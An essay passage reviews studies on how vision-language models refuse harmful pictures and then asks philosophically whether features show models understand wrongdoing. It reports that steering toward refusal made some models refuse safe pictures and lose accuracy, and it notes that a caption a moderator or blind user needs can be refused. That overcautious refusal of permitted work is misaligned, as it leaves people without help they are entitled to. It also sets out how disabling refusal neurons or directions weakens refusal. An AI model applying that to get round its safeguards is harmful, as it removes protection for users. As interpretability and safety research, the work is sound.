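When the image contained the harmful request as text, refusal rates rose to between 61% and 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read in the image. Written words can matter more than the rest of a picture, as with the typographic errors in CLIP. But the difference may partly come from how clearly each image conveys the harm, since a written request states exactly what the user wants, while a picture of a man at a laptop could represent either fraud or office work.

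### The neurons that control refusal

Li and colleagues then searched for "safety neurons", meaning individual neurons that cause the model to refuse. They ran the search once with text prompts and once with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 ordinary pictures, all with the procedural question. Each search had three steps:

1. They kept the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. This reduced about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates.
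2. They set each of the top 500 candidates to its average value on harmless prompts and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its answer with a refusal. They confirmed a neuron only if this effect was clearly larger than the typical effect for 300 control neurons.
3. They disabled the confirmed neurons and repeated the search, for up to three rounds in all, because other neurons can take over. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text search found 76 neurons, then 22, then 7.

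The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model (88 on average), less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on new prompts from the same collections and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection.

The image search found at most nine neurons in any model and none in two of them. Disabling these neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on new pictures from the same collection. On pictures from outside that collection, the effect ranged from a 6.3-point drop to a 3.7-point rise. Li and colleagues suspect that the neurons respond to surface features of the first collection, where over 80% of the harmful pictures came from one source.

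Disabling the text neurons also reduced refusal when the harm was only in the picture. With harmful pictures and the procedural question, refusal fell by 9 to 33 points in nine of the ten models. Neurons found using text alone therefore help the models refuse harmful pictures too. Disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it raised refusal by 24 points.

These experiments reveal little about how the models recognize harm. Li and colleagues selected neurons by whether the model refused, so that their probes wouldn't just learn to detect things like weapons. Their method would miss a neuron that detected violence in pictures but didn't lead to refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures recognition of harm and support for refusal separately in text-only models, using a probe for the first and a different score for the second.

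In some models, the text neurons mostly affect the wording of refusals. Disabling them in Qwen3.5-9B removed many stock phrases such as "I cannot", but GPT-4o still classified most of those answers as refusals.

### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also looked for the directions $\mathbf{v}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_k$ that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. They removed these directions from the model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ and measured how much refusal fell:

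$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The effect almost stopped growing after five directions with text, but kept growing up to 50 with images. The paper concludes that five directions are enough to capture safety in text, but that images need at least 50. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, with random directions for comparison.

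| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

These figures don't support the conclusion very well. Removing five text directions lowered refusal by only five points, so most of what makes this model refuse harmful text remains without them. With pictures, removing a single direction lowered refusal by 30 points. After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the drop is 25 points for one direction and 28 for fifty, so almost all of the effect specific to harm comes from the first direction.

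Three other Qwen models fit the researchers' account better. In these models, the effect on pictures grew by 9 to 35 points when the number of directions increased from five to fifty, although the study gives no random comparison for them. Li and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that every visual safety mechanism is spread out in this way.

### Refusal directions taken from text

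Two months earlier, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text also works on pictures. They computed each model's direction from malicious requests it refused and everyday instructions it answered. Then they had five models write captions for 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures.

Steering with this direction initially caused many refusals of harmless pictures. One of the models, Molmo2, refused 99.2% of the safe pictures and 97.1% of the unsafe ones. The researchers found that pictures in general moved the model's activity towards refusal, whatever they showed. To correct for this, they subtracted the average activity on randomly coloured images, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and steered only when what remained pointed towards refusal. With $\mathbf{d}$ as the refusal direction at length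 1, the steering vector is proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\; (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \mathbf{d}\right)\,\mathbf{d}$$

This table shows the percentage of pictures that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
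| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to represent harm. Without steering, Molmo2 refused almost none of the unsafe pictures. But the steering depends on activity already in the model, so it could separate unsafe pictures from safe ones only if Molmo2 already represented them differently. Molmo2 therefore had information about the harm that it didn't use to refuse.

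That information may still reflect a picture's subject matter rather than harm. The researchers computed the direction using safe pictures that are easy to tell from the unsafe ones, so an unsafe picture may differ from its safe partner in showing blood or a weapon. The test doesn't include harmless pictures that show blood, such as one of a surgical operation.

Steering also raised the share of safe pictures that InternVL3.5 refused from 0.5% to 10.3%, and lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of questions about images from 50.8% to 38.2%. The study counts every refusal to caption an unsafe picture as an improvement, even though a moderator or a blind user may need that caption.

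### How both results can hold

Three models appear in both studies. This table compares their refusal rates on harmful pictures, in percent, without any intervention.

| Model | Request for a caption | Unrelated harmless question | Request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 | 25.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 | 17.5 | 93.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 | 5.5 | 57.8 |

The studies used different pictures and counted refusals differently, but the large gaps suggest that refusal depends heavily on what the model is asked to do. A model that usually refuses to explain how to do what a picture shows has probably recognized the activity. It may still caption a similar picture because captioning seems harmless.

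The neuron search and the steering results are also compatible, because a direction combines many neurons. Suppose a harmful picture raises each of 1,000 neurons by 0.1, and a direction of length 1 gives them equal weights of about 0.032. Activity along the direction rises by about 3.2, but disabling any one neuron lowers it by only about 0.003. A search that tests neurons one at a time would find nothing, even though the direction captures the whole signal.

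Li and colleagues removed neurons and directions to see whether refusal fell, while D'Incà and colleagues added a direction to see whether it rose. Strongly adding a refusal direction can increase refusal even if the model normally makes little use of that direction for pictures. Both studies suggest that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to refuse text and pictures. As with refusal directions that work across languages, this doesn't show that the model recognizes harm in the same way in both.

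### The same picture with different wording

A harmless-sounding question can become dangerous because of the picture with it. Xiao, Cui and colleagues called this cross-modal safety drift in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (September 2026). In a pilot test, a model answered safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm, but only 53.3% when the harm was in the picture.

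To test the effect of wording, one study paired each of 300 harmful pictures with two versions of the same request. One version stated the harm, while the other referred only to the activity in the picture. The study compared each model's activations on the two versions along a refusal axis and an axis for the meaning of the input. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions were close together on the meaning axis but far apart on the refusal axis.

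This suggests that the models represented the meaning of the two versions similarly but leaned towards refusal mainly when the text stated the harm. However, a single axis can't capture everything a request means, so the models could have detected the same activity in both versions without inferring the same intention.

The researchers also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. They judged that the model overlooked the danger in 37% of the cases and responded to it without treating it as a safety problem in the other 63%. In one overlooked case, the picture showed a woman pointing a gun at a man, and the user asked how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation. The model gave ordinary communication advice. In one of the other cases, the user asked how to swap the parts of a "mechanical item". The model identified the item as a firearm and then gave general advice on changing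 its parts.

The split is only a rough guide to what the model recognized. The model may have recognized the gun even if its answer never mentions it. The firearm answer isn't clearly a failure, since people maintain guns legally. Some other examples don't involve wrongdoing. In one, a user wants to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture shows a person with one arm.

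Xiao and colleagues also measured the model's attention to signs of danger. In the layers most closely connected with refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while the harmful parts of pictures received 2.98% of the attention to the image. This is weak evidence that the model pays too little attention to danger in pictures, because an image usually has many more tokens than a short question. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word out of six would receive about 17%, and 30 harmful image tokens out of 1,000 would receive 3%.

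Their steering experiments give better evidence. They took the model's average activity on harmful text it had refused and subtracted its average activity on dangerous picture-and-text pairs it had failed to refuse. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the resulting vector increased the tendency to refuse much more for the dangerous pairs than for ordinary questions about images. Since the added vector was the same for both groups, the model must already have represented them differently. As in the other studies, though, the ordinary questions were easy to distinguish from the dangerous examples.

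The researchers then adjusted the direction using 300 dangerous pairs and 217 ordinary ones. On a benchmark of pairs in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't just refusing more often. Once steered to consider safety, it could apparently make better use of the picture.

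### SAE features and matched pictures

No published study appears to have tested SAE features for deception or wrongdoing on harmful pictures and matched harmless ones. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) ran an SAE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a safety benchmark of pictures. But it compared average feature activity over the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which features distinguish a harmful picture from a similar harmless one.

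The closest test concerns physical danger. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) uses 355 pairs of construction-site pictures, made by pasting the same worker close to an excavator in one picture and far from it in the other. Both pictures in a pair show the same objects, but only one shows a worker at risk.

Zhou trained SAEs at five places in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best single feature for detecting a worker had an AUROC of 0.857, and the best for detecting an excavator had 0.826. The best feature for whether the worker was in the danger zone had only 0.548, hardly better than guessing. A probe that used all the activations at the same layer reached 0.824, so the model represented the worker's position, but no single feature captured it. The SAEs were trained on only about 45,000 images, and a larger dictionary with more training data might contain such a feature.

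The model's answers also depended more on which objects were present than on the danger. It called 84.5% of the near pictures hazardous, but also 74.1% of the far ones. When Zhou removed the worker, the figure fell to 11%. Adding a worker far from the machine raised the model's hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker into the danger zone. Because the model often labeled harmless arrangements hazardous, a high rate of warnings, like a high rate of refusals, does not prove that a model recognizes the harm itself.

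The probe for the worker's position performed near chance on unedited photographs, with an AUROC of 0.521. It may have learned something specific to the edited pictures, such as how a single pasted figure moves along level ground.

Larger sets of paired pictures now exist for other kinds of harm. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) contains 10,115 pairs, each with one question and two pictures, and the question is safe with only one of the pictures. For example, a question about planning an event may be harmless alone but unsafe with a picture of a riot. Such pairs hold the wording constant but not necessarily the subject of the picture. If the safe picture showed a birthday party, a feature that simply responded to riots would pass the test. The safe picture would need to show something closer to a riot, such as a peaceful protest on the same street.

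## What it would take to show an understanding of wrongdoing

Suppose researchers ran the missing tests and found a feature that fired on a riot but not on a peaceful protest in the same street, both in pictures and in ten languages. It would still be a partly philosophical question whether the model understood that anything was wrong. The argument that it did would have four premises:

1. The feature responds to the same content across languages and images.
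2. Words and pixels therefore cannot explain the response.
3. What the feature tracks is wrongdoing, not a topic.
4. Tracking wrongdoing in this way is understanding it.

### The same content in every form

The first premise is well supported for features of ordinary concepts such as size and number, at least across languages. It has much less support for harm, where most of the evidence comes from probes and directions rather than features.

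The argument could rest on a group of features instead of a single one. Because of feature splitting, a dictionary might have one fraud feature for English and another for Korean, with the same effects in later layers. But researchers would have to choose the group before they run the test, because if they could add features afterwards, they could make a group that covers almost anything.

### Learned associations and where a concept comes from

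A large number of learned associations might explain why a feature fires on both a Korean sentence and a photograph, though no single word or visual pattern can. A model can learn from the many translations in its training text that "fraud" and its Korean equivalent predict similar words. It can learn similar associations between words and pictures from captions. If people usually write "burglar" under photographs of a man in a balaclava at a window, training on captioned images will make such photographs activate a text feature for burglary.

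The early layers might also convert text in other languages, such as Korean, into something close to its English equivalent, and an English feature would then respond to the result. This can't fully explain shared features, since models trained without English also develop them, but it may explain much of the sharing in models trained mostly on English.

Testing for mere association requires cases that the associations don't cover. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and is right 83% of the time on some test. The other uses a formula that ignores air resistance and is right 76% of the time. The table scores higher, but only the formula gives an answer for a time that isn't listed.

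A feature that had only linked translated words and typical captions could produce the results in the table. But it should fail to fire on a Swahili story about a grocer who drills out his brass weights and fills the holes with cork, if the story includes no word for cheating. The treacherous-turn feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on passages with almost no shared vocabulary, so some features probably go beyond lists of words, at least in English.

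Even if a feature originated in translations and captions, the model might still have the concept. People also acquire many of their concepts from other people. Chen and colleagues describe a theory of reference on which someone alive today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects her to him. Some philosophers argue that language models refer in the same way, through the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that reference requires contact with the world through senses and a body, or an intention to communicate, which they say models lack.

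A feature's origin may matter more for what the concept is about. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the view that an internal state represents something if that is its function, and that training can give it this function through a kind of selection. On this view, firing on anything else is an error. But if training selected a feature because it helps predict the vocabulary of writing about deceit, its function is to represent that topic, and firing on a lecture about lying is not an error.

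Beckmann and Queloz also point out that a model learns a distinction only if it helps with prediction. The distinction between wrongful and innocent deceit surely helps, since stories about fraud tend to continue with anger, police and lawyers, while stories about surprise parties tend to continue with laughter and cake. This gives us reason to expect a model to represent the difference somewhere, though not necessarily in the feature labelled "deception".

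### Magicians, bluffs and white lies

To show that a feature tracks wrongdoing, researchers would need cases that involve deceit or wrongdoing but not both. The table pairs five such cases with similar ones whose moral status is different or clearer.

| Case | Is there deceit? | Is it wrong? | Matched case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A magician pretends to read a volunteer's mind | Yes, and the audience expects it | No | A medium uses the same trick to take a widow's savings |
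| A poker player bets heavily on a weak hand | Yes, within the rules | No | The player marks the cards |
| An undercover officer joins a smuggling ring under a false name | Yes | Disputed | A smuggler joins the customs service under a false name |
| A man tells his aunt he loves the jumper she knitted | Yes | Disputed | He says it so that she will leave him her house |
| A man openly knocks a woman down and takes her bag | No | Yes | He knocks her down to save her from a bus |

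A feature for acts of deceit should fire on both cases in each of the first four rows. A feature for wrongful deceit should fire on the medium and the marked cards but not on the magician or the bluff. Neither feature should fire on the open robbery, because it involves no deceit. A feature for wrongdoing in general should fire on the robbery but not on the rescue. Without the robbery case, a researcher could easily conclude that a feature for wrongful deceit tracks wrongdoing in general.

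Researchers can't simply score the disputed cases as right or wrong, but they can check whether the feature's strength changes with details that people consider relevant, such as whether a judge authorised the undercover operation. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) gives the example of Anna, a journalist who lies to her family about a trip to a dangerous area so that they won't worry. Dishaw stipulates that she should have told them the truth, but still credits her with a partial moral understanding of her situation because she treated both the lie and her family's worry as relevant.

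A feature that passed all these tests could still track something that usually accompanies wrongdoing, such as illegality or what people condemn. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises the same problem for probes that supposedly detect truth, since the labels in the training data might fit "widely believed by experts" nearly as well as "true". Illegality is fairly easy to rule out by testing the feature on acts that are cruel but legal, but condemnation is much harder because a model learns about right and wrong largely from what people have written about it.

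The defender can answer that a child who learns morality from her community is in the same position. No finite set of examples can prove that she is following the rule "this is wrong" rather than "people around me disapprove of this". She shows one sign of having the concept when she begins to criticise things that everyone around her accepts. A comparable test for a feature would be whether it fires on text that praises a cruel custom.

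### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Distinguishing a topic from a wrong assumes that we can separate describing an act from evaluating it. Bernard Williams, among other philosophers, doubted this for some concepts, which he called "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Cruel", "selfish" and "courageous" are thick because each describes an act and normally also conveys that it is good or bad. "Right", "wrong", "good" and "bad" are thin because they evaluate an act but barely describe it.

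According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams considered the use of thick concepts both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is cruel depends on the facts, and if it is cruel, that often gives someone a reason not to do it.

"Treacherous" and "swindle" seem to be thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, while "secret" and "hidden" seem mainly descriptive. Other words are hard to place, and there may be no clear answer to whether "honest" is partly evaluative. A feature that tracked treachery would represent more than a topic, but it would not detect wrongness in general.

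Philosophers disagree about whether a thick concept can be separated into a neutral description and an evaluation. On a simple view, calling an act "rude" means that it causes offence by showing a lack of respect and is bad for that reason. John McDowell argued against this kind of analysis with the example of an outsider who can't enter into a community's moral outlook, even in imagination. If the analysis were right, the outsider could learn the description and apply the community's word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought the outsider couldn't do this without some grasp of the evaluation.

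The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a reply by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who defend separability. They analyse "distributively just" as meaning roughly that a distribution is good and has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution with them good. On this analysis, description and evaluation are distinct parts of the concept. An outsider still can't apply it without knowing which properties the community considers good, so the outsider's failure doesn't prove that the parts are inseparable.

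Passing the tests would be much stronger evidence that a model understands wrongdoing if wrongs have no non-evaluative property in common. If all wrongs did share one, such as harming people without their consent, a feature could pass by detecting that property, and the model would not need to evaluate anything. Some philosophers hold that no such property exists, a view called shapelessness. If they are right, a feature that sorted varied new cases correctly would have to track evaluative similarities among them.

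A model isn't a complete outsider in McDowell's sense, though. Its training text is full of people blaming and excusing one another, so it could learn to predict their verdicts as an anthropologist might. An anthropologist can grasp the point of a moral outlook without sharing it. Sorting cases well could therefore show that a model understands what a community counts as wrong, but not that it shares the community's view.

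A model might also represent deceit and badness with separate features. Only the two together could track wrongful deceit, so a search for a single wrongdoing feature would fail even though the model had the relevant information. Finding separate features wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute, because a sparse autoencoder may split a concept for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Thick concepts also complicate the comparison between languages. Societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it. If a feature for courage fired identically on texts from all these societies, the model might be applying one society's concept to the others. For concepts like these, somewhat less overlap between languages could be a sign of better understanding.

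### Three standards for understanding

Even a feature that tracked wrongdoing perfectly would show understanding only by some standards. The least demanding standard is reliable sorting. A good spam filter meets it by sorting scams from honest emails, though few people would say the filter understands fraud. Chen and colleagues call accounts that equate understanding with successful performance "ability-based", and people roughly assume such an account when they treat a benchmark score as a measure of understanding.

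A stricter standard requires the feature to affect what the model infers and does. A person who recognises a fraud as wrong can also infer that the victim has grounds for complaint, that the culprit owes the victim something and that an honest mistake would have deserved less blame. The person also treats the wrongness as a reason not to commit the fraud. If a feature fired on every fraud but had no effect on conclusions like these, the model would contain a signal for wrongdoing that it didn't use.

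Beckmann and Queloz apply a version of this standard to features. They treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects varied appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts, and principled understanding connects facts through a general rule. On their account, the Golden Gate Bridge feature gives Claude 3 Sonnet something like conceptual understanding of the bridge.

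They consider the objection that this proves too little, because any system that predicts complex data well will contain variables that correlate with things in the world. A variable can correlate with the bridge without being about it in the way a person's concept is. They answer that a feature also has to play a causal role in the model's behaviour and help explain the model's success. They take the steering experiment as evidence that the bridge feature meets this requirement.

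Even if Beckmann and Queloz are right about the bridge, their argument supports a weaker conclusion about wrongdoing than the defender needs. A feature for the topic of deception also connects varied appearances of one thing and affects what the model writes. By their standard, it could give a model conceptual understanding of deception without any understanding that deception is usually wrong.

They also stress that models use a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms at once. In tests of logic, for example, researchers found a circuit that handled the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to its subject matter often overrode it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. Similarly, a model could have a feature that tracks wrongdoing and still refuse or comply mainly because of a dangerous-sounding word.

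Friedman and Duede object more broadly to inferring states of mind from a model's internal activity, because probes may not distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence while preparing a defence. Acceptance may change when only the practical stakes change, but belief should not. They conclude that researchers need to study behaviour across many contexts, alongside the internal evidence. A model might similarly treat fraud as wrong only while it plays the part of a careful assistant, and researchers couldn't detect this by measuring a feature only in that setting.

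The most demanding standard comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, who defended an account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015). On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong has to judge correctly that it is wrong and why. She also needs six abilities, at least to some extent:

1. She can follow someone else's explanation of why the act is wrong.
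2. She can explain it in her own words.
3. She can conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong.
4. She can draw the right conclusion from the reasons in a similar case.
5. If she learns that the act is wrong, she can give the right reason.
6. She can do the same for a similar case.

Someone who understands why it is wrong for the seller to lie about his car's brakes can explain that he is hiding a danger the buyer would want to know about. She can also see what changes if the seller believes the brakes work, or if the buyer knows they are faulty and only wants the car for scrap.

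Hills distinguishes this from knowing that something is wrong because a reliable person has said so. In her example, a woman whose seriously ill friend has asked for help to die consults a priest and simply trusts his answer. She may then know what to do, but she doesn't understand why. A model's training text contains reasons and arguments as well as many moral verdicts, so the model isn't limited to taking verdicts on trust as she does. It could still have memorised a fluent explanation, so the abilities that involve similar cases matter most for testing it.

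No record of a feature's activations could meet this standard, because only the model as a whole can give and follow explanations. A feature could still be part of the evidence, since researchers could remove one that represents the buyer's ignorance and check whether the model's explanation changes.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-personal experience is important for achieving it. Knowing right from wrong takes more than sorting examples correctly. The emphasis on experience also makes it harder to attribute moral understanding to a system that may never have experienced betrayal or guilt.

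Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price. The manager can explain perfectly well why this would be wrong, but doesn't see its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Dishaw concludes that the manager lacks part of moral understanding, namely how wrongness bears on what to do. In another version, the manager concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does so anyway, and his only failing is in motivation.

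A model that represents a request as harmful and then complies with it resembles one of these managers, but its compliance doesn't show which. The model may not treat the harm as a reason to refuse, or it may conclude that it should refuse and then fail to do so. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to look for evidence that the model reached that conclusion.

### What steering can show

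Steering provides some evidence about a feature's role in inference and action. It shows that a feature can make a model produce related content, but a feature that only represents the topic could do that too. When researchers increased the activation of Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy feature, the model planned a lie, but this doesn't show that the feature represents lying as wrong.

Research on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, used a more informative kind of intervention. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity. The researchers then altered the activity so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, and the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much more convincing than merely making the model produce more Othello moves, because one specific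 change had the consequences that follow from the rules of the game.

An equivalent test for wrongdoing would change the moral status of an act without changing the facts. A researcher could give a model a story about friends who lie to keep a birthday party secret, and raise the candidate feature to the strength it reaches in a case of fraud. If it is a topic feature, the model should write more about lies and secrets. If it represents wrongdoing, the model's account of what the friends did should stay the same, but add that they owe an apology. In that case, lowering the feature on the story about the car should produce an account that still reports the seller's lie but doesn't treat it as wrong.

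A feature that only makes the model use the language of blame might also pass this test. To rule that out, the researcher could ask questions whose answers need no moral vocabulary, such as whether the deceived person would lend these friends money next month. The closest published experiment studied OLMo-3's "moral subspace", which is a set of directions rather than an SAE feature, and didn't test whether the subspace's effect on moral judgements carries over to other languages or to images.

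### The defender and the sceptic

The defender can best argue that models partly understand wrongdoing. Models connect the same ordinary concepts across languages, and some features respond to a sequence of events rather than to particular words. In English, at least one kind of harm direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, so some models represent more than the topic. Training a model to predict text favors such representations, since people react very differently to a fraud and a surprise party. The defender can add that understanding comes in degrees, and that people also learn right from wrong from others, rely on shortcuts and sometimes ignore what they know. It would be unreasonable to require more of a model before crediting it with any understanding.

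The sceptic can accept all of those results, and accept that models understand something about morality, but still object that the results don't fit together into one argument. The evidence that features are shared across languages and images comes mainly from features for things like bridges and sizes. The direction that best separates harm from topic was tested only in English, and the directions that affect moral judgement are in yet another model. No one has shown that a single feature, or a group of features chosen in advance, has all of these properties. So the features labelled "deception" could respond to deceit in every language and in every picture without representing whether it is wrong. A model that explains well why fraud is wrong may deserve some credit for understanding it, but the evidence for that is the explanation and how well it extends to new cases, not the shared feature.
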